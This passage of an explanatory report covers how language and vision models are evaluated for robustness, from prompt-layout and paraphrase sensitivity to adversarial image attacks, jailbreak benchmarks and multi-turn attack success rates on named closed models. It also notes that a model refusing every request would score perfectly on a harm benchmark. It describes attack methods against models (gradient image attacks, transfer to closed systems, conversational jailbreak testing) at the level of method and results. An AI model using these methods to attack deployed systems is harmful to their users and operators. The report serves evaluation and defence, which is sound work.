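| 30 billion | 125 million | Prompting, by 11 | Prompting, by 7 |
| 13 billion | 13 billion | Fine-tuning, by 11 | Fine-tuning, by 8 |
| 30 billion | 30 billion | Prompting, by 2 | Level |

Prompting's advantage in the first row disappears when the models are the same size. This weakens the conclusion that prompting made GPT-3 robust. It doesn't contradict Awadalla and colleagues, because they measured distance from a fitted line, and a model can move closer to that line while its accuracy on shifted data rises. Mosbach and colleagues also had no useful result on a third dataset, about duplicate questions, because most of their models did no better than always giving the most common answer.

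Mosbach and colleagues found that accuracy on HANS depended on how they chose among checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during fine-tuning. Only the largest models did well when they chose by in-distribution accuracy, but smaller models also did well when they chose by accuracy on HANS itself. In one experiment, 50 HANS examples were enough to identify the good checkpoints. A tester who selects a model this way needs fresh examples for the final score, because the shifted data has already been used to make the selection.

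### New layouts

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) changed only the layout of prompts. It treats a layout as a series of fields, each with a label such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a space for the text. Two layouts are equivalent if they have the same fields with the same labels in the same order. They may differ in capital letters, separators, spacing and the numbering of options, so "Passage: … Answer: …" could become "PASSAGE - … ANSWER - …". Further rules exclude combinations that nobody would normally write.

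The researchers sampled 10 layouts for each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, keeping the instructions and the solved examples the same. For layouts *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, they defined the spread as

$$\text{spread} = \max_i\, \text{acc}(p_i) - \min_i\, \text{acc}(p_i)$$

The median spread was 7.5 points across versions of LLaMA-2 and Falcon, two families of open models. Chance can explain only part of this. If a model's answers under the ten layouts were independent, accuracies near 50% on 1,000 items would typically span about 5 points. Answers to the same items are usually correlated, so the spread expected from chance is even smaller.

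Some spreads were above 70 points. In a task with four possible labels, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing would give about 25%, so the model was probably favouring one wrong label with the colons in place. A tester who saw only the 4.3% result might have concluded that the model could not do the task.

Layout could also change which model scored higher. Sclar and colleagues compared two LLaMA-2 models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters. When one model led by at least 2 points under one layout, the other led by at least 2 points under another layout 14.1% of the time. Both leads were statistically significant in 76% of these reversals, so testing more items under a single layout would not have revealed the problem.

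The measured sensitivity also depends on how answers are scored. When the researchers required the reply to begin with the exact label, 24% of single changes, such as a different separator, moved accuracy by at least 5 points. That fell to 11% when they used the valid label with the highest probability under the model. Some of the apparent sensitivity therefore comes from replies in an unexpected form.

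Because the spread is a maximum minus a minimum, it tends to grow as testers try more layouts. Going from 10 to 20 layouts would add at least 5 points for about 17% of tasks. Testing 320 layouts on 1,000 items each would take 320,000 answers, so Sclar and colleagues used a search method called Thompson sampling. For each layout *i*, with *S*ᵢ correct answers out of *N*ᵢ so far, the method draws a plausible accuracy from

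$$\theta_i \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha_i + S_i,\; \beta_i + N_i - S_i)$$

where αᵢ and βᵢ express what the tester expected beforehand. It then tests the layout with the highest draw on a small batch of new items and repeats. Half of the budget goes to finding the best layout and half to finding the worst, for which the method picks the lowest draw. In a trial with 51,200 answers, the result was within 1 point of the true spread, compared with 4 points when the researchers divided the answers equally among the layouts.

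With this method, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points across 320 layouts and a maximum of 56.2. These models are now old, but the problem has also appeared in a later one. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) rewrote the solutions to the example problems in a mathematics prompt. The accuracy of Llama-3-8B, an open model from 2024, dropped sharply, and many of its replies were empty. Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting a range of scores across layouts when comparing models. Somebody building a product can reasonably test only the layout it will use.

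### New wording

Rewording a prompt is closer to real use, because two people rarely ask for the same thing in the same words. Testers can write paraphrases by hand, generate them with a language model, or replace words by rule. HELM's misspellings are a simple case of replacement by rule, as are some of DecodingTrust's restyled sentences, in which "do" may become "doth" (*aiXamine*, 2025).

*Evaluating the Robustness to Instructions of Large Language Models* (Ni, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tested six models on the same items, varying only the instructions. Each item contained a sentence mentioning two people, organisations or other entities, and the model had to identify how they were related. The researchers presented this either as a multiple-choice question, which was a familiar format for the models, or as a classification task, which was less familiar. They wrote three paraphrases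 of each instruction and measured robustness by the standard deviation of the F1 score across the wordings.

The 11-billion-parameter version of Google's Flan-T5 had a standard deviation of 1.3 points on one dataset with the familiar form and 2.4 with the unfamiliar one. On the hardest dataset, the figures were 0.1 and 3.0. Three other models showed no consistent pattern, but they often scored so low that their stability is little evidence of robustness, because a model that gets almost everything wrong under every wording also has stable scores.

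Software can do a first check that a paraphrase has kept its meaning. One method is to ask a second model whether each version implies the other, as it should if they mean the same thing. Another is to compare vectors that represent the sentences, but this can miss small words that change the meaning. "Take the tablets with food" and "Do not take the tablets with food" share most of their words and may well get similar vectors.

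### New names and numbers

A tester who suspects that a model has memorised a question can keep its structure and change the details. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, did this with 100 questions from GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. They turned each question into a template with slots for names and numbers, along with conditions such as divisibility, so that nobody ends up with half a child. They then generated 50 versions of each, 5,000 questions in all. (GSM1k, which a later section covers, approaches the same suspicion with newly written questions.)

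The table shows accuracy for six of the 25 models. In the last column, the questions also contain an irrelevant statement, a change discussed below.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | With irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 22.4 |
| Llama3-8B-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
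| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Most models did worse on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers did more harm than changing the names. Scores also varied among the 50 sets of 100 questions, by more than 12 points between the best and worst for Gemma2-9B. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models were imitating solutions from their training data and could not reason logically. Their own table gives little support for this in the case of the strongest models. GPT-4o barely changed and o1-mini improved slightly. (Some figures for weaker models look like copying errors. Two versions of Gemma-7B have identical scores of 25.6 on the new questions, although they scored 50 and 33 on the originals.)

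Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in the ICLR Blogposts article *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, objected that variation among the 50 sets is to be expected. If a model answers each question correctly with probability *p*, its accuracy on *n* questions has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For Gemma2-9B, with p = 0.791 and n = 100, this simple model predicts a standard deviation of 4.1 points. The observed standard deviation was lower, at 3.0 points, which makes sense because some templates are consistently easy and others consistently hard across versions.

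The size of the drop is also uncertain. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether the 50 new scores differed from the original score, but they treated the original score as exact even though it rests on only 100 questions. For a model that scores 88%, the standard error is 3.2 points, so the 5.9-point drop of Phi-3.5-mini is less than twice the standard error. Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that extensive statistical testing adds little to their main point, but they accepted that their results are not significant under the assumptions of Ivanova and colleagues.

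Those assumptions ignore the fact that each original question has 50 versions of its own. Długosz and colleagues took account of this when they re-ran the test on 20 of the models. For a question from template *t*, they used

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{correct}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \cdot \text{variant} + u_t$$

where "variant" is 0 for the original and 1 for a new version, and u_t is the difficulty of the template. A negative β₁ means that the model does worse on new versions of equally hard templates. The change was statistically significant for 8 of the 20 models. If there were no real effects, 20 tests at the usual 5% level would give about one significant result, so some of the drops are probably real. The other 12 models may have dropped too, since 100 original questions are too few to detect a change of a few points reliably.

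A real drop could still result from harder arithmetic, because many of the new questions contain larger numbers. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' example template, the original total was 62 toys, but the new totals range from 100 to 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in this template right 82.1% of the time with the new numbers and 86.6% of the time with smaller ones. That 4.5-point difference is close to the model's overall drop, but it comes from a single template. For Llama3-8B-instruct, the difference was only 0.8 points.

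To check this across all the templates, Długosz and colleagues added a measure of the numbers in each question to their equation:

$$\gamma = \sum_{n} \log_{10}|n|$$

A question containing 62 and 8 has a γ of 2.7, and one containing 300 and 50 has a γ of 4.2. After controlling for γ, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models. Having the model write a short program, which a computer then ran, also removed the effect of large numbers. For phi-2, a small Microsoft model, the drop itself disappeared, which suggests that the model could set up the problems but made arithmetic mistakes.

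Whether a model failed at reasoning or at arithmetic matters little to a user who needs the right answer, but it matters for the claim that models only imitate solutions they have seen. Only a drop in accuracy that arithmetic errors can't explain would support that claim. Długosz and colleagues found no explanation other than learned patterns for the drops in Gemma2-9B and the mathematics model Mathstral, but both drops disappeared when the solved examples in the prompt had a different format. All 20 models tested were open models from 2024 or earlier with fewer than 30 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about current systems.

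### Drops, flips and worst cases

Testers can summarise the same set of answers in several ways. For *n* items with *k* variants each, let c_i0 be 1 if the model answers the original item *i* correctly and 0 otherwise, and let c_ij be the same for variant *j*. Two common scores are

$$\text{drop} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \Bigl(c_{i0} - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} c_{ij}\Bigr)$$

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}\bigl[c_{ij} \neq c_{i0} \text{ for some } j\bigr]$$

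The flip rate is the share of items on which the model's answer changes from right to wrong or wrong to right in at least one variant. A third score, worst-variant accuracy, is the share of items the model gets right in every version, as in HELM's robustness score.

In this invented example, three models answer 100 items in the original wording and in two paraphrases. The upper rows show how many items had each pattern of answers.

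| Original, paraphrase 1, paraphrase 2 | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right, right | 78 | 50 | 70 |
| Right, right, wrong | 1 | 15 | 0 |
| Right, wrong, right | 1 | 15 | 0 |
| Wrong, right, right | 1 | 15 | 0 |
| Right, wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Wrong, wrong, wrong | 19 | 5 | 20 |
| **Accuracy on original** | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| **Average accuracy on paraphrases** | 80% | 80% | 70% |
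| **Drop** | 0 points | 0 points | 10 points |
| **Flip rate** | 3% | 45% | 10% |
| **Worst-variant accuracy** | 78% | 50% | 70% |

Models A and B have the same accuracy under every wording, so reporting only the drop in accuracy would make them look equally robust. But on each paraphrase, Model B misses 15 items it answered correctly in the original wording and correctly answers 15 others it had missed. Its worst-variant accuracy is 50%, close to the 51% (0.8³) expected if its success on each version were independent. Model C has the largest drop but is more consistent than B.

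The right score depends on which failures matter in practice. The drop in accuracy may be enough for a company that sorts a million messages and only needs the totals to be right. The flip rate matters more for a patient who could get a different answer by rephrasing a question about a medicine. Reports should give the flip rate alongside accuracy, because a model that is always wrong has a flip rate of zero. Models can also change their answers when the wording stays the same, so testers need to run the original prompt twice to measure how often this happens. A later section covers repeated runs, including results for agents given paraphrased tasks.

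### Changes that alter the question

The main error in tests of this kind is using a paraphrase that changes the question. The model may answer the new question correctly but be marked wrong because the tester uses the original answer key. In the study by Ni and colleagues, one of the original instructions asks "Which option can be inferred from the given Sentence?", while a paraphrase asks for the option that can be "reasonably derived". In one item, the sentence says that a man has long been an active member of an architects' institute, and the options include that he works there and that he and the institute have no known relation. A reader might think it reasonable to conclude that he works there, even though the sentence does not imply it.

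Faulty paraphrases distort worst-variant accuracy most. Suppose 5% of paraphrases change the right answer, and a perfect model correctly answers every question as worded. Its average accuracy on the paraphrases is measured as 95%. With ten paraphrases per item and faults spread at random, only about 60% of items (0.95¹⁰) have no faulty paraphrase, so its worst-variant accuracy is measured as about 60%.

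The irrelevant statements in GSM-Symbolic raise the same problem. In one question about how many kiwis Oliver picks over three days, the irrelevant statement is that five of them were smaller than average. Several models subtracted those five. With such statements added, accuracy fell steeply for every model, including OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as evidence that models turn statements into calculations without understanding them.

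*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the test with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original questions with irrelevant statements were not public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new statements for 945 usable questions. Accuracy fell by amounts similar to those in the original study. GPT-5.5 then accepted only 117 of the new statements as truly irrelevant. One rejected statement, that three of a basketball player's baskets had later been confirmed as two-pointers, could well change his total. On the 117 accepted questions, accuracy fell by at most 2 points, and none of the drops was statistically distinguishable from zero.

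The GPT-4o version was the one current at the time of the original study, so its recovery must come from the change of questions. This is good evidence that ambiguous statements caused much of the drop in the new set, and perhaps in the original one. It is weaker evidence that models ignore irrelevant information, because a language model chose which questions to keep and may have rejected the very statements that distract language models. Claude Opus accepted 36% of the same statements, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5, and agreement between the two was low (κ = 0.32). With only 117 questions, a small drop could also go unnoticed.

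Human review avoids this circularity. Reviewers can answer the original and altered questions without seeing the key or any model's answer. If their answers to the two versions differ, the pair needs correcting or removing. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked 10 generated questions from each template, then rechecked any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. Examining the items that flipped also helps, since faulty paraphrases tend to be more common among them, but estimating how common they are overall requires a random sample.

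If a share *q* of the paraphrases is faulty, the chance that a random sample of *m* contains at least one is

$$1 - (1-q)^m$$

If 5% of the paraphrases are faulty, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. So if reviewers find no faults in 60 paraphrases, the tester can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% are faulty. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes a sample of about 300. A tester who has checked only 60 therefore can't tell whether a 2-point drop comes from the model or from the paraphrases.

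## Testing with deliberately hostile inputs

Testing with blurred photographs and reworded questions samples the ways an input can vary. An attacker searches for a variation that does damage, and random sampling is a poor substitute for that search. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the example of a system that fails on one in a billion inputs. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure, but an attacker who searches for one may still find it.

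### What the attacker wants, sees and can change

Before attacking a model, the tester has to define a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge, permitted changes and number of tries. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. For example, an attacker who may replace the whole picture can always change what the right answer is.

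An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives the particular answer the attacker wants. Often only some errors matter. The maker of a virus scanner, for example, worries much more about malicious programs that pass as harmless than about harmless programs flagged as malicious. An attacker may want a chatbot to give a reply that its developer has forbidden, or an agent to take an action that the user never authorised.

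An attacker with white-box access knows the model's design and parameters and can compute its gradients, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and read the outputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming, as cryptographers do, that the attacker knows how any defence works. The defender may still keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and impossible to extract. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet this standard, but a fixed vector added to every output doesn't, because an attacker could work it out by comparing actual outputs with expected ones.

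For images, testers usually limit how much each pixel can change. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8. People hardly notice such a change, and it doesn't alter the right answer. Real attackers have no reason to respect this limit, as the apple labelled "iPod" showed. Carlini and colleagues defend testing within it as a minimum requirement, because a model that fails under tiny changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

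The number of tries matters most for black-box attacks, which can need more than 100,000 queries, because a provider might notice that many and block the account. An attacker who has a copy of the model doesn't face this risk, and Carlini and colleagues can think of few realistic cases in which someone could run 100 steps of computation but not 1,000.

### Searching for a damaging image

With the threat model fixed, attacking an image *x* with right answer *y* becomes a problem of maximisation:

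$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell\bigl(f(x+\delta),\, y\bigr)$$

Here δ is the change to the image, ℓ is the loss, and the condition limits the change in each pixel value to ε.

A simple linear model shows how such small changes can matter. Suppose the model's score for the right answer exceeds its score for the nearest rival by *w* · *x* + *b*. The worst permitted change moves every pixel value by ε in the harmful direction and reduces this lead by

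$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If every weight has size 0.001 and ε is 8/255, the worst change lowers the lead by about 4.7. Randomly raising or lowering each value by the same amount typically shifts the lead by only about 0.01, because most of the effects cancel. A model can therefore withstand visible random noise and still fail on an invisible, deliberate change.

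In a deep network the harmful direction varies from one image to the next, so the attack has to proceed in small steps. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the most common method, repeats

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Bigl(x^t + \alpha \,\text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x\, \ell(f(x^t), y)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

For each pixel value, the sign of the gradient shows whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. The attack moves every value by α in that direction. The projection Π then returns any value that differs from the original by more than ε to within that limit. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) also uses this search for a defence called adversarial training, which trains the network on the damaging images the search finds. Jia and colleagues tested CLIP models hardened with this method.

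### AutoAttack and robust accuracy

PGD leaves several choices to the tester, and a bad choice can make a fragile model look robust. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) removed most of these choices by combining four attacks with fixed settings into a standard test called AutoAttack.

Two of the four are improved versions of PGD. They start with large steps and check progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of recent steps have raised the loss, or the best result has stopped improving, they halve the step and continue from the best image so far. They differ in the loss they use. One uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss, whose gradient almost vanishes when a model gives its answer a probability close to 1. A developer can cause this, even by accident, by multiplying all the model's scores by 1,000. Every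 prediction stays the same, but the attack no longer knows which way to move. The other version therefore uses a ratio. If *z* are the scores for the classes, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third highest, the basic form is

$$\text{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

If the scores are 10, 8 and 5 and the first class is correct, this gives −0.4. Multiplying all three scores by a thousand doesn't change the result.

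The other two attacks are FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer, and Square Attack, which tries random changes and uses no gradients. Robust accuracy uses the same worst-case rule as HELM. It is the share of images that the model classifies correctly both unaltered and after each of the four attacks.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than 10 percentage points. The table shows four defences for CIFAR-10, with a bound of about 8/255.

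| | Defence A | Defence B | Defence C | Defence D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 93.5 | 81.3 | 79.3 | 89.7 |
| PGD version, cross-entropy | 89.5 | 79.7 | 40.0 | 61.7 |
| PGD version, ratio loss | 0.0 | 41.2 | 32.3 | 59.5 |
| FAB | 0.0 | 40.7 | 79.3 | 60.1 |
| Square Attack | 35.8 | 48.0 | 20.4 | 66.6 |
| All four attacks | 0.0 | 40.2 | 18.5 | 59.5 |
| Originally reported | 31.4 | 43.2 | 52.4 | 62.5 |

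A tester who used only the cross-entropy attack would have rated Defence A the most robust of the four, although two of the other attacks succeeded on every image. On Defence C, FAB failed on every image and random search did best. Combining the attacks lowered the score further, because they succeeded on different images.

Accuracy measured under attack is only an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy, because a better search might succeed where the tested attacks failed. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard, adopted it as its standard. By 2022 the leaderboard covered more than 120 defences and listed the best known accuracy for each alongside the AutoAttack result, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). A defence that withstands a fixed set of attacks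 often fails against an attacker who adapts to it. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues showed this in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) by breaking thirteen published defences.

### Signs of a weak attack

A tester usually can't prove that an attack is strong, but some results show that it is weak. The checks that Carlini and colleagues recommend mostly rely on the principle that an attacker with more freedom or information should never do worse.

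| Check | Result to expect from a sound attack |
|---|---|
| Allow larger changes | Success rises or stays level |
| Allow unlimited changes | Success reaches 100% |
| Double the number of steps | Success hardly changes, because the search had already finished |
| Compare with a single-step attack | Many steps do better than one |
| Compare with a gradient-free attack | The gradient-free attack succeeds on very few extra images |
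| Try thousands of random changes | They succeed less often than the attack |
| Fix the random numbers in a randomised defence | The attack succeeds |

A score higher than any defence could achieve suggests that the attack is faulty. For example, if an attacker may change every pixel value by up to half of its range, they can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

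When random search beats a gradient attack, as on Defence C, the usual explanation is gradient masking, where the defence makes the gradients useless but images that cause the model to fail still exist. An attacker can get round this by searching without gradients, or by building images against a similar undefended model and trying them on the defended one.

Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence could pass every check on the list, so passing does not prove that an evaluation is good. They also ask testers to report accuracy without any attack, since a defence that harms ordinary performance may not be worth using where attacks are rare.

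### What a proof adds

To get a certified bound, the tester tries to prove that no damaging change exists within the limit. In the linear example above, the worst permitted change lowers the right answer's lead by 4.7. If the lead on some image is 6, no permitted change can alter the answer, so the tester doesn't need to search for one.

Deep networks have no such simple formula, and a proof may fail even though the image is safe. The share of images with a correct answer and a successful proof is therefore a lower bound:

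$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}$$

The proven lower bound on a model's accuracy under attack can be close to the upper bound found by attacking it. For one classifier of handwritten digits, trained so that its robustness could be proved, Croce and Hein cite a certified accuracy of 93.32% and measured 93.96% under AutoAttack. No attack within the same limit on image changes can bring the classifier's accuracy on those test images below 93.32%.

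When these two studies appeared, most certification methods worked only on networks designed for them, and checking even a modest ordinary network often took too much computation. For larger changes to CIFAR-10 images, certified models did not yet perform as well as adversarially trained ones. A certificate also covers only the images tested and the changes specified. Proving that a model withstands changes of 8/255 on 1,000 photographs does not guarantee its answer on another photograph, or on one of the same photographs rotated by ten degrees.

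### Attacks on vision-language models

An attacker can influence a vision-language model's answers through an image. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) tested two open models, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, on 500 questions from VQA v2, a set of everyday questions about photographs. With full access to each model, they altered the images using untargeted projected gradient descent (PGD) and left the questions unchanged.

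| Largest change to a pixel value | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4 | 42.8 |
| 2/255 | 80.4 | 36.2 |
| 8/255 | 79.0 | 33.0 |
| 16/255 | 76.8 | 36.2 |
| 128/255 | 67.4 | 37.4 |
| 255/255 | 51.4 | 31.4 |

Fox and colleagues conclude that Llama was more robust than LLaVA in relative terms, because its accuracy fell by at most 10.4 points, compared with 36 for LLaVA. They suggest that Llama's design and much larger training set may have helped.

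The results don't support that comparison, because the attack fails two of the checks above. Llama's accuracy rises from 33.0% to 37.4% as the limit grows from 8/255 to 128/255, even though every change allowed under the smaller limit is also allowed under the larger one. At 255/255 the attacker may replace the whole picture, yet LLaVA still answers half of the questions correctly. A strong attack should find pictures that mislead the model even on any questions it could answer from the text alone. The attack ran for 5 to 30 steps, and Fox and colleagues acknowledge that the computing required kept them from fully exploring other numbers of steps and step sizes.

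The test setup raises further doubts. Llama scored 42.8% here, while Meta reports 75.2% on the full dataset. Fox and colleagues attribute most of the gap to details such as prompt formatting. Because Llama already got most questions wrong, it had less accuracy to lose. Fox and colleagues also accepted any reply that contained a reference answer, or was contained in one, so "unknown" would count as correct where the reference was "no". The study shows that both models lose several points under changes too small to notice, but a buyer can't use it to judge which is safer.

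Stronger attacks resulted in much lower accuracy. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, attacked the smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B with a limit of 8/255. Its accuracy on VQA v2 fell from 75.5% to 26.3% under 100 steps of one of AutoAttack's PGD versions. It fell to zero under a longer procedure that attacked each image in several ways and tried again wherever it had failed. Fox and colleagues used a different model and scoring method, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap between 79% and zero.

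Malik and colleagues then replaced LLaVA's image encoder, an ordinary CLIP, with adversarially trained encoders. The table shows results averaged over four question-answering datasets, with 500 images from each.

| Image encoder | Clean | One attack | Longer procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 54.5 | 12.5 | 0.0 |
| FARE, adversarially fine-tuned to stay close to CLIP | 48.5 | 25.9 | 14.2 |
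| AdvXLCLIP-L, adversarially trained on web images and text | 51.9 | 32.5 | 25.9 |
| The same, with adversarial training of the rest of LLaVA | 49.4 | 34.0 | 30.2 |

The most robust version loses about 5 points of clean accuracy and still scores 30% under the longer procedure. FARE trails AdvXLCLIP-L by 6.6 points under the single attack and by 11.7 under the longer procedure, so the choice of attack affects the comparison. Adversarial training did not help when LLaVA kept its ordinary encoder. Clean accuracy fell to 36.5%, and accuracy under the longer procedure remained at zero.

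Another defence, which needs less computation, added random noise to each image before the model saw it. This raised accuracy under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models, and it still helped when the attack averaged its search over several noisy copies. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that noise does not protect against an adaptive attacker with full knowledge of the system, which is the attacker that matters by the standard of Carlini and colleagues. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend noise only as a practical defence against attackers who know less.

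Testers can't compute gradients for closed models, but they can use open models to create adversarial images and then try them on closed ones. Fox and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which such images misled Google's Bard in 22% of image descriptions and OpenAI's GPT-4V in 45%. Both systems are now old, but the study shows that withholding a model's parameters does not by itself prevent these attacks.

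### Hostile text

PGD is hard to apply to text because it relies on small changes to the input, and a word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. A small step along the gradient from the vector for "dog" usually ends at a point that matches no word. This is a bigger obstacle than the number of possible inputs. Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 allow about 10⁹⁴ combinations, but an image has far more permitted variants even at 8/255, and PGD can still search them by following the gradient.

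Fox and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Carlini and others, which found that text attacks on safety-trained language models often failed because the methods used to search for hostile inputs were too weak. Image attacks succeeded on models with similar training. A low success rate for text attacks is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than a low success rate for image attacks.

Text lacks a natural measure of the size of a change, since adding "not" is a tiny edit that reverses the meaning. Tests of harmful requests may have no original input to stay close to. The threat model therefore has to limit the attacker in other ways, such as by specifying whether they write the user's messages, the system prompt, or only a document the model reads. The last case matters a great deal for agents, because a web page or email from a stranger can end up in an agent's prompt.

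The usual score is the attack success rate:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{attempts that achieve the attacker's goal}}{\text{all attempts}}$$

For a classifier, testers normally count only images that the model classified correctly before the attack, so the attack success rate equals 1 − (robust accuracy ÷ clean accuracy). Defence D above has a clean accuracy of 89.7% and a robust accuracy of 59.5%, so attacks succeed on 34% of the images it had classified correctly. For a chatbot, someone has to decide whether each reply is harmful, and the rate depends on what they count as harmful.

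Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness* benchmark tests language models with 1,000 prompts that ten full-time specialists wrote to draw harmful replies. Each prompt is a single message. Graders label each reply "not harmful", "low harm" or "high harm". Low harm includes material on which companies' policies differ, such as conspiracy theories and graphic violence. High harm, the only category that counts in the ranking, covers replies that almost anyone would reject, such as hate speech.

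Whether low-harm replies count can decide which model ranks first. Suppose one model gives 40 low-harm and 10 high-harm replies, and another gives 5 and 15. The first wins if only high-harm replies count, and the second wins if both kinds do. The ranking also doesn't measure usefulness. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score, so testers also need to run harmless requests, just as they report clean accuracy for images.

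A fixed list of prompts becomes less useful over time because developers can train their models on those prompts, or on similar ones, without making the models any better at resisting new ones. The prompt writers' experience can also bias the results. Scale AI's specialists had practised mainly on Llama-2, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Scale AI notes that this could help those models, which might have seen such attacks in training, or hurt them, because the writers knew their weaknesses best. To limit the bias, the specialists wrote 91.5% of the prompts without any particular model in mind, and a colleague who had not seen any replies made the final selection. These precautions don't stop a list from ageing, and Scale AI marked the benchmark as deprecated as of January 2025. Testers can write new items, as DecodingTrust did to create a harder test than AdvGLUE, but scores on the new list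 can't then be compared with scores on the old one.

### One prompt or a whole conversation

Few attackers stop after one refusal. In a multi-turn test, the attacker sees each reply and can adjust the next message. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compared multi-turn with single-turn testing on 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells AI security products and so has a commercial interest in finding that models need extra protection.

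Each model received 2,006 single prompts, 30,090 in total. The multi-turn part consisted of 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations. The table shows the attack success rates for nine of the models, ordered from lowest to highest multi-turn rate.

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% | −26.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% | +9.0 |
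| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% | +18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | +21.9 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% | −34.7 |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% | −34.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% | +19.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% | +55.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% | +54.2 |

The two tests rank 13 of the 36 possible pairs of these nine models in opposite order. Only three of the 15 models did worse than Nova 2 Lite on single prompts, but none did better in conversations. Gemini 3 Pro beat all three Nova models on single prompts and did far worse than any of them in conversations. A buyer who had seen only the single-prompt results could easily have chosen the wrong model for a public chatbot.

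An attacker with several turns can always begin with the message that works in one. If both tests had used the same requests and the best available attacks, attacks over several turns would have succeeded at least as often as single prompts against every model. Against the Nova models, their success rate was 26 to 35 percentage points lower. That gap is too large for chance, so it must come from differences in the requests or tactics. The same reasoning exposed the weak attack on Llama. Nova 2 Lite's 7.9% is the success rate for these particular conversations. An attacker who could also use Cisco's single prompts could expect about a third of those prompts to succeed.

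The extra turns may not fully explain the rises either, because the material differed for every model. Conley and Chang describe their design as comparative rather than causal. Their team also chose the prompts partly for their high success rates, so the percentages do not estimate how often attacks succeed in ordinary use.

Small differences in the multi-turn ranking may be due to chance. With about 466 attacks per model, the usual formula gives Nova 2 Lite a margin of error of 2.4 points. That formula treats every attack as independent, but each conversation contained nearly five attacks on average. If attacks within a conversation tended to succeed or fail together, the margin could be as large as 5.4 points, which is more than the 3.3 points by which Claude Opus 4.5 trails Nova 2 Lite. Gemini 3 Pro's rise is far larger than either margin. The success rate is the share of attacks that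 succeeded, and the share of conversations with at least one success would probably be higher.

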